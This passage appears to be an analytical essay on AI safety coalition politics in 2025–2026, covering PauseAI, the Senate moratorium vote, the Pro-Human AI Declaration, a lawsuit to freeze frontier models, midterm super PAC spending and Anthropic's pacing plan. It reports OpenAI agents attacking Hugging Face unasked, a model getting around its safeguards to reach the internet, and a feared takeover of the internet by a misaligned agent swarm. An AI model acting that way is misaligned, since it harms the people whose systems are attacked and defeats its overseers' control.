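But a candid message may move few people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the 300 London marchers with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures in the same period and stopped a data centre. The comparison is suggestive, but signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the residents were protecting their own town. The developer can also build somewhere else, and the signatures don't show that the residents would support a treaty.

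Speed is also of limited use to a group without public support. PauseAI's leaders say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public backing. They add that if one government acts overnight without an organised public behind it, the next can reverse the decision just as quickly. Transformer argues that AI safety, by working mostly behind the scenes, left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. This is a good objection to working quietly, but a small group can also campaign publicly.

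### The debate over PauseAI

Critics have called PauseAI both too narrow and too broad. Its only public demand is a pause under a binding treaty, and its leaders say it has built a presence in more than fifteen countries in three years for under $600,000.

One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a pause was the wrong demand. The critic argued that registers of models and chips, compulsory safety tests and security standards would slow companies down and have other benefits, whereas a pause would only cause delay. A defender replied that such rules achieve little unless someone can order a halt when a model fails. PauseAI's leaders regard the pause as a means to an end and say they would back a better option, but they argue that a movement can't unite behind a carefully hedged list of policies. Choosing a simple demand is reasonable if other organisations work out the details.

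The same critic called PauseAI's protests juvenile and claimed that protesters had called company heads evil. Asked for evidence, the critic found a video with chants such as "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" and admitted the mistake. Another participant thought that chant was tame. Someone else attacked PauseAI over an embarrassing press release, which apparently came from Stop AI, a different organisation. The mix-up was unfair to PauseAI, but it supports the worry about reputation, because if people who follow the subject confuse the two groups, the public probably will too.

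The critic who had brought up the press release also said that only a dozen or so people were attending the protests, and advised PauseAI to emphasise extinction less for now. The critic expected people angry about plagiarism and lost jobs to turn out in larger numbers, though this might align PauseAI with the left. The London march was a step towards this approach, but one marcher, who favours such collaborations, objected that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak about existential risk, so the complaint may concern a single speech.

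Even a group with one demand can't control why people join it. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of its recruits care much less about extinction than about other grievances. Its volunteers therefore try to bring every conversation with a politician or journalist back to extinction.

Some sceptics fear that PauseAI will rouse the public and lose control of it to more skilful politicians. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to protect Americans from the railway companies but may have ended up helping those companies suppress competition. AI companies could likewise obtain a treaty exemption for their "safety research" and carry on while everyone else had to stop. PauseAI's leaders answer that they have a clear demand and a code of conduct, and can stop a national chapter from using the name. These measures can keep a chapter on message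 but can't stop a legislator from writing the exemption, so PauseAI depends on policy groups to read the drafts and try to prevent it.

### Preparing for a sudden shift in opinion

Coalitions take a long time to build, and AI may develop too fast for them. After the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, one safety advocate argued that groups should instead prepare for opinion to change suddenly, as it did after the release of ChatGPT. At the summit, governments gave safety a single paragraph in their joint statement, and the US vice president, JD Vance, began his speech by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. The advocate concluded that AI safety had too many opponents to win by gradual persuasion, and that a large coalition would demand too many compromises.

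The outline compares possible moments for action by how likely they are, how much they would help and how hard they would be to use. An AI disaster ranks highest. It might persuade national-security officials and a frightened public to act, and a small alliance with them could be enough. The advocate thought mass unemployment was almost certain, but it might come too late, and the leaders of a movement about jobs might regard catastrophic risk as a distraction. To be ready, groups would need written plans, people who can drop other work at short notice, and the courage to say unpopular things that will later look right.

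PauseAI's leaders also expect a sudden opening, but they argue that only a movement that already exists can use it. The strategy could also fail if the first disaster is too large to recover from, or if people get used to a series of small ones. Politicians in a hurry may also pass whatever text is available, including one that a company wrote. It is therefore worth drafting good bills early, and a coalition that gathers its votes slowly will need them too.

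## What have broad alliances achieved in law, the courts and elections?

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. This is probably still the clearest victory for a broad alliance of people worried about AI. Since then, similar mixes of groups have endorsed a declaration of principles and sued five AI companies, and several political networks have spent tens of millions of dollars on the November 2026 midterm elections. The results of those later efforts are much less clear.

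### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium, such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, argued that companies couldn't follow fifty different sets of rules and still stay ahead of China. But Congress had passed few AI laws, so the moratorium would mostly have removed rules without replacing them.

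People opposed the moratorium on state AI laws for different reasons. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to defend laws they enforce. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the federal government taking power from the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against using AI to imitate a musician's voice, and child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots. AI safety groups had little hope of a federal law on frontier models, so they wanted states to keep the power to pass their own. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have opposed the bill if she had.

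A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its contents have to concern money. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to a $500 million fund, so that states wanting a share would have to stop regulating AI. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, they would need four Republican votes for a majority.

Cruz tried to keep Blackburn's support by shortening the moratorium to five years and adding exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She agreed, then changed her mind about a day later, saying that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and for privacy. Blackburn and a Democratic senator, Maria Cantwell, then proposed removing the moratorium. Cruz voted for their amendment, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

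The margin therefore exaggerates how many senators objected. Once a few Republicans had defected, the rest had nothing to gain from defending an unpopular measure that was going to lose. Pressure from the alliance is only one possible reason those few defected. Governors and attorneys general tend to resist losing power to Washington whatever the subject, and Blackburn had a law in her own state to protect. These senators might have voted the same way if AI safety groups had not been involved.

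Members of an alliance to block a proposal need only prefer the existing rules to the proposed ones, even if they reject each other's reasons. A governor who dislikes most regulation could oppose the moratorium because Washington was imposing it, while a union could oppose it because it wanted much more regulation. If the two tried to write a federal AI law together, they would probably disagree about which systems it should cover, who should enforce it and whether it should override state laws.

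Congress also makes it easier to block a bill than to pass one. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that a determined opponent has several chances to stop or dilute a bill. If a bill has to get through a committee and a full vote in each chamber and then win the president's signature, with an independent 70% chance at each of these five stages, it has only about a 17% chance of becoming law (0.7⁵), because its opponents need to block it at only one stage.

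The moratorium's opponents couldn't rely on this second advantage. Republican leaders were determined to pass the budget, so the alliance had to win a majority to remove the moratorium from it. That makes the victory more impressive, although the alliance still didn't have to agree on a replacement.

The vote did not settle whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as federal preemption. Opponents of state AI laws tried again in the autumn. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the president was pushing to stop state regulation, while some of his prominent supporters saw unrestrained AI as an obstacle to the "golden age" he had promised. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement.

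A draft executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws was already circulating, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025). In December, Trump signed an order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that this had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate. That seems too strong, because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The administration has to persuade a court or Congress to override it. But the threat of losing federal money may well deter states from passing new AI laws.

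In March 2026 the White House was promoting a national framework for AI, according to *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). Eight months later, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Congress still had not regulated the technology. The alliance of July 2025 has therefore kept its Senate victory, but its members have to defend state laws against the administration one at a time.

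### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, people from many of the same constituencies met for three days in New Orleans to write down what they supported. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) lists Steve Bannon, the Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders among those who signed the resulting document. The Future of Life Institute published it on 4 March. The launch statement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), described the document as defining the principles of a growing "pro-human movement".

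*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opens with a warning about a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors and companions and then in most jobs and positions of authority. Its principles come under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and making companies accountable. Specific demands include an off-switch on powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before children can use them, legal liability for developers, and no legal personhood for AI. The signatories also repeat the October 2025 statement's demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence.

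By the summer, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It prominently names Bannon, Yoshua Bengio, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. A text with this many demands rarely attracts so wide a range of people.

One explanation is that most of the principles leave the hard choices for later. A union and a nationalist can both oppose concentrated power, even if the union wants stronger bargaining rights and the nationalist wants to break up companies he regards as hostile to conservatives. Sunstein thought this kind of agreement on abstractions was useful for writing constitutions, while Stix and Maas warned AI coalitions against it. The off-switch and the limits on superintelligence are more concrete, but they would bind only a few companies, so most of the signatories gave up nothing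 by supporting them.

The declaration's principles were also popular in a poll by its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. In *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters wanted human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, and few people would choose less human control when given that choice. Their answers also don't show what they would give up to get more control.

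The declaration is long, but its signatories' later record is thin. Bannon and Bernie Sanders were both on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly in September, but they disagreed there about China. In the midterms, the teachers' federation helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, which targeted four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election. That was a reasonable choice for a union whose allies are mostly Democrats, but joining it would have been awkward for the declaration's conservative signatories.

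Signing the declaration doesn't commit an organisation to a common campaign or make it a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with a similar name. Any success of that coalition therefore shouldn't automatically count as the declaration's.

### A lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from building more capable AI systems. Their demand was much narrower than that of the declaration's signatories, and they took it to a judge instead of a legislature.

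The four groups want the court order for different reasons. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes them all. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, cited chatbots that had pushed children towards suicide. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable Education Fund talked about jobs, schools and electricity bills. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen accused executives of taking risks at the public's expense. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, whose concern is closest to AI safety, complained that companies were handing AI research over to AI itself. This is the kind of "incompletely theorized agreement" that Stix and Maas recommended, in which groups support the same action for different reasons.

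The order would ban each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best current one. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also want to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems. The freeze would leave today's chatbots on the market, so it would not directly address the harms to children that Istook described. She argued that if companies lose control of the systems they are racing to build, the protections her group has spent years fighting for won't be enough.

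The case depends on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
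- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developers may be unable to contain

No California statute plainly forbids a company from building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs have to connect these practices to more general rules. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on state policies that promote safe frontier AI, prevent public nuisances and protect computers from unauthorised access. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

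They also have to show that they have a right to sue. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court decided that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting its resources to counter the practice it complains about. This is presumably why the four groups say, as ABC News reports, that they have diverted resources from other planned work because of the threat from advancing AI models.

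Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's statement to financial regulators, filed two days before the lawsuit, that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Common Dreams reports that their lawyer, the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, considers it illegal to release a product known to be unsafe in any respect.

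These statements are embarrassing for the defendants, but an executive's guess about the future doesn't prove that the company's present conduct is unlawful. The evidence of actual intrusions is probably stronger. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and a court can examine who was harmed and how. But a judge could respond to an intrusion with a narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation of AI systems during tests, and leave the companies free to train larger models.

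A freeze would also be hard to enforce. A new model may be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at following instructions, so the court would need a measure of "more capable". Critics of the pause letter made the same complaint about the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". The order would bind only the defendants, so their competitors in China and elsewhere could carry on.

As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. So far the coalition has won publicity but has not changed the companies' legal position.

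State governments have filed similar lawsuits without joining the coalition. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September he asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

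On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court as the non-profits, also accusing it of creating a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's case has better prospects than the coalition's, partly because an attorney general doesn't have to show that he has lost money, and partly because a judge can order safer practices without deciding whether anybody may build a more capable AI.

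After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company had already had serious security failures that summer, which would have been reason enough to stop, so the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit worked.

In another case, other plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, though companies also face a lawsuit for racing. If a court ordered a freeze, the companies would be obeying a judge, which raises much less concern under competition law than an agreement among themselves.

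### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the election money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Public First wanted stricter rules and supported candidates from both parties. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage classifies as AI Populists, attacked politicians they considered too close to the industry.

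Published totals differ a great deal because they count different things.

| Measure | Industry side | Safety and populist side |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates in federal filings, to 6 November, reported by Gage | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Networks' own totals, reported by NDTV Profit | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First alone) |

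The networks' own totals may include issue advertisements and spending on state elections. Money also moves between committees, so adding up all their payments counts some of it twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) found that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, of which $47 million went to other committees. The committee itself reported no direct spending on candidates. All these figures predate the post-election reports, which were due on 3 December, so the final totals may be somewhat higher.

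Even so, the AI industry's main network did not outspend the people campaigning for stricter rules. Both sides spent much less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million) and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee ($166 million).

The two largest networks spent most of their money on primaries, in which a party's voters usually choose its candidate. The Intercept's analysis of election filings, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), put their primary spending at $50.7 million. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The November results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of most of the money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the networks' change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

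Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network paid for one telling voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". An earlier advertisement for Gober mentioned only investment in American technology (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A vote for either man may therefore reflect the voter's opinion of Trump and not of AI.

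### The results by party

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 Public First supported (59%). But Leading the Future supported many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. The table lists the general-election candidates Gage names for each network, except most of Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
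|---|---|---|
| Supported by Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer. Won: Pete Ricketts |
| Supported by Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
| Opposed by Tomorrow Together | None | Lost: Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan |
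| Opposed by Guardrails Alliance | Lost: Jimmy Gomez | Lost: Husted, Flint, Jay Feely, Buckhout |

The populist groups could claim that all 11 of their targets lost. Husted is on both lists, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans.

Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026) reports that Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats in the midterms after a recount in Minnesota, and that Republicans had lost nine Senate seats. Two House races in Louisiana were headed to runoffs on 12 December, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

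Almost every result in the table is what one would expect if the AI money had no effect. If each of the nine Republican targets had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). But in a national wave, a swing large enough to defeat one vulnerable Republican will defeat most of the others. The chance of all nine losing could then be far above 13%, and closer to 80% if the results were very strongly correlated. The groups may also have picked opponents who already looked weak.

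In Florida's 25th district, the two networks reversed the usual pattern. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won, which suggests that party mattered more than which network supported a candidate, though one race can't establish this.

Gomez's defeat is the only one of the ten that a swing from Republicans to Democrats clearly can't explain. He is a Democrat and lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom Guardrails Alliance supported with $300,000, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But many voters were dissatisfied with sitting politicians that year, and he might have lost even if the group hadn't supported her.

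AI may also have contributed to the wave. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned against data centres and beat Republicans. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. If attacks like these moved many votes, the wave should not be treated as separate from AI. But that would not show that the networks' advertisements caused it, because the candidates could have made the same attacks without them.

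Researchers could estimate the effect of the money by comparing the swing in the targeted districts with the swing in similar districts that the groups did not target. They would need to match the districts on how vulnerable the incumbents looked before the spending began.

Primaries offer a cleaner comparison because the serious candidates usually belong to the same party. Public First spent $15 million to help Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, although he had also started as an outsider in a crowded field. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a challenger from the left with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. Public First lost the race in which it spent far more, which is at least a reason not to assume that money decides these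 contests.

### Data centres and the ranking of AI

Local votes on data centres are easier to interpret than votes for candidates because the ballot question was about data centres. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. All but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, so the two counts must include different measures, but the industry lost almost everywhere in both.

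Left-wing and right-wing populists both opposed the data centres. They could vote against a building that might raise their electricity bills without sharing a view of AI, or having one at all. Campaigners are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so 40 out of 41 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The measures slow the construction of data centres in particular places, but don't regulate what anyone trains in existing ones.

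People's answers about AI depend a good deal on whether pollsters ask how worried they are or how much AI matters to their vote.

| Poll or report | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025, in Gold | Should the government keep AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% said yes |
| Edelman, November 2025, in Weigel | Do you want AI used more in everyday life? | 17% did |
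| NBC exit poll, November 2026, in NDTV Profit | Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds expected more harm |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026, in Gage | How much did AI and data centres affect your vote? | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| Polls before the election, in HR NEWS | Where does AI rank among the issues that decide your vote? | Not yet high |

The last two rows can both be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, immigration and the war, but in a ranking she has to choose among them. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it would have counted someone who cared only about her electricity bill. The polls indicate that most voters are worried about AI and that the worry affected some votes, but they don't show that many people would change parties over the regulation of frontier models.

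Politicians seem to have noticed public concern about AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor. Donalds then backed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. McAdams, another of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than industry money.

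Passing a law will still require Republican votes. Republicans had 53 Senate seats before the election, so a loss of nine leaves Democrats and their allies with 56, four short of the 60 they usually need to end debate. They would need even more Republican votes to override a Trump veto. Public First had hoped to elect Republicans who would provide those votes, but apart from Ricketts, most of those it supported lost.

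## Should AI companies and their employees be part of the coalition?

Public First and Guardrails Alliance both wanted stricter AI laws in the 2026 midterms, but they could hardly have merged, because they disagreed about whether to take Anthropic's money. A coalition that admits AI companies will probably lose some of the unions and populists who see those companies as the opponent.

Some groups describe themselves partly as opponents of the AI companies. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, opens its website with "Big AI has lobbyists." Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that her group had tested messages about "AI oligarchs" on voters and recommended them to Democrats in Congress. The conservative organiser Brendan Steinhauser told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Can Republicans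 STOP AI Doom?*, that even trillions of dollars from big technology companies probably wouldn't move public opinion much, because Americans don't trust those companies.

This distrust extends to companies that ask for regulation. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Micah Lasher, who beat Alex Bores in New York, said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. Lasher treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike, although money linked to them had been on opposite sides. Some opponents of AI also dismiss warnings of extinction as industry hype, as Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out. An AI company's chief executive who joins the coalition and repeats the warning may only confirm their suspicion.

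### What the companies could contribute

AI companies would have to carry out any slowdown, so they could begin one before a legislature acts. Their staff know how quickly models are improving and what has gone wrong in internal tests. A warning can also be more persuasive when it comes from someone who would lose money by acting on it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed offer. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly.

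Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which was speeding up progress, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. This resembles the "surgical pause" that some participants in the Effective Altruism Forum debate preferred, although Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting.

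Other company heads responded quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Sam Altman agreed and that Demis Hassabis thought the essay pointed the right way but left details to work out. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That plan differs from Amodei's because it would let a company keep using its most advanced models internally to build better ones, which was Amodei's first worry.

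Amodei's plan has three steps, and he committed Anthropic only to the first.

| Step | Commitment in September | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic committed alone, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI | Evaluators had begun work at Anthropic |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | None | Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed training separately |
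| Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | None, since this is for governments | The United States had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

The delay at Anthropic is the most substantial of these measures. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay is at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI's September delay came after a model got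 around its safeguards and reached the internet.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new frontier model and can't start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would then reduce the number of models it builds in a year by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 43%. If AI systems cut development time to 10 days, even the 14-day wait would more than halve the number. The rule therefore has little effect today but could have a large one in the runaway that Amodei fears. The real effect would be smaller than these figures suggest, because a company can keep working with its older models during the wait.

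### Why don't the leaders simply agree to stop?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) asks what exactly prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause, since all four say AI endangers humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one was a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She thinks they could probably work out how to verify an agreement and get the leader of China to talk to them. Dony Christie, who organised a picnic about AI risk in San Francisco in October, chose a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic for a similar reason. In Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), he asks why people from the two companies can't just meet there and work out a deal.

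The law is one obstacle. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Plaintiffs have already accused several companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

Another answer is that the leaders may not want to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it. Someone who believes this opposes a pause, which is different from trying and failing to negotiate one.

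Leaders who would like to slow down may also have little trust in one another. Suppose each of the four companies would slow down if it were at least 70% sure that all the others would keep their word. If each gives every other company an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all three comply is 0.8³, or about 51%, so none slows down, although all four are willing. If inspectors raised the 80% to 95%, the chance would be about 86%, and all four would slow down. This is why Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any later promise. But if the agreement also needed a Chinese company that seemed only 50% likely to comply, the chance would drop to about 43% and the agreement would fail again.

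These difficulties are real, but they don't fully answer Grace. A company can admit outside evaluators without its rivals' consent, and Amodei offered to do so five months after she wrote. The leaders could probably have done more of the preparation sooner.

### Profits and promises

Two days after the non-profits sued the AI companies in November, a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance told AI safety advocates to stop looking for friends among the companies. The adviser, who had managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and posts as themayadecline (2026), argued in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* that any rule that meaningfully reduces existential risk will also reduce profits. Anthropic now has public shareholders, the adviser wrote, so it will put profit first like any other large corporation. The adviser concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will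 be an ally when substantial checks on their power are under discussion. The adviser also called Anthropic's reputation as the "good" company a hollow branding exercise, citing a weak bill that Anthropic had circulated earlier in the year.

The link between safety and profit is looser than this. A company that delays alone loses customers to its rivals, but if a law delays all of them, each loses much less and may even gain if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. So a company may support a fairly strict rule for selfish reasons. Amodei has also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, which is hard to explain by profit alone, although he risks nothing by saying so until Congress votes. Nobody has yet been able to test the adviser's prediction, which is about how companies will behave when a strong law is close to passing.

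There is already evidence about lobbying, however. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future. On 30 November he and Altman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If a coalition admitted OpenAI because of that essay, it would have a member whose president had helped fund the other side's campaign.

Company promises can also change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable, and the policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to a summary by the German novelist Karl von Wendt, Anthropic has since said that it would be good for the world to have the option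 to slow down or pause, but that it can't pause alone because its rivals are less cautious.

This is the critics' best evidence, because a promise to stop is most valuable in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and Anthropic's new condition releases it from the promise in that case. The delay nine months later shows that the company may still slow down without a pledge, but its partners can't rely on a decision it is free to reverse.

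Outsiders also can't easily check the November delay because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. On 26 October, the company had already disclosed to investors, as a business risk, a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in September and on 9 November. The blogger still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The releases are weak evidence against a delay, since a company can release models it trained earlier while postponing the next one. The embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

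Some critics who welcome Amodei's steps object to his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". A successful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though a less powerful one, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to accept the downsides of leading.

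Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Lifland and Amodei could campaign together for embedded evaluators, but they could not both belong to a coalition that demands a pause.

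### Employees are not their employers

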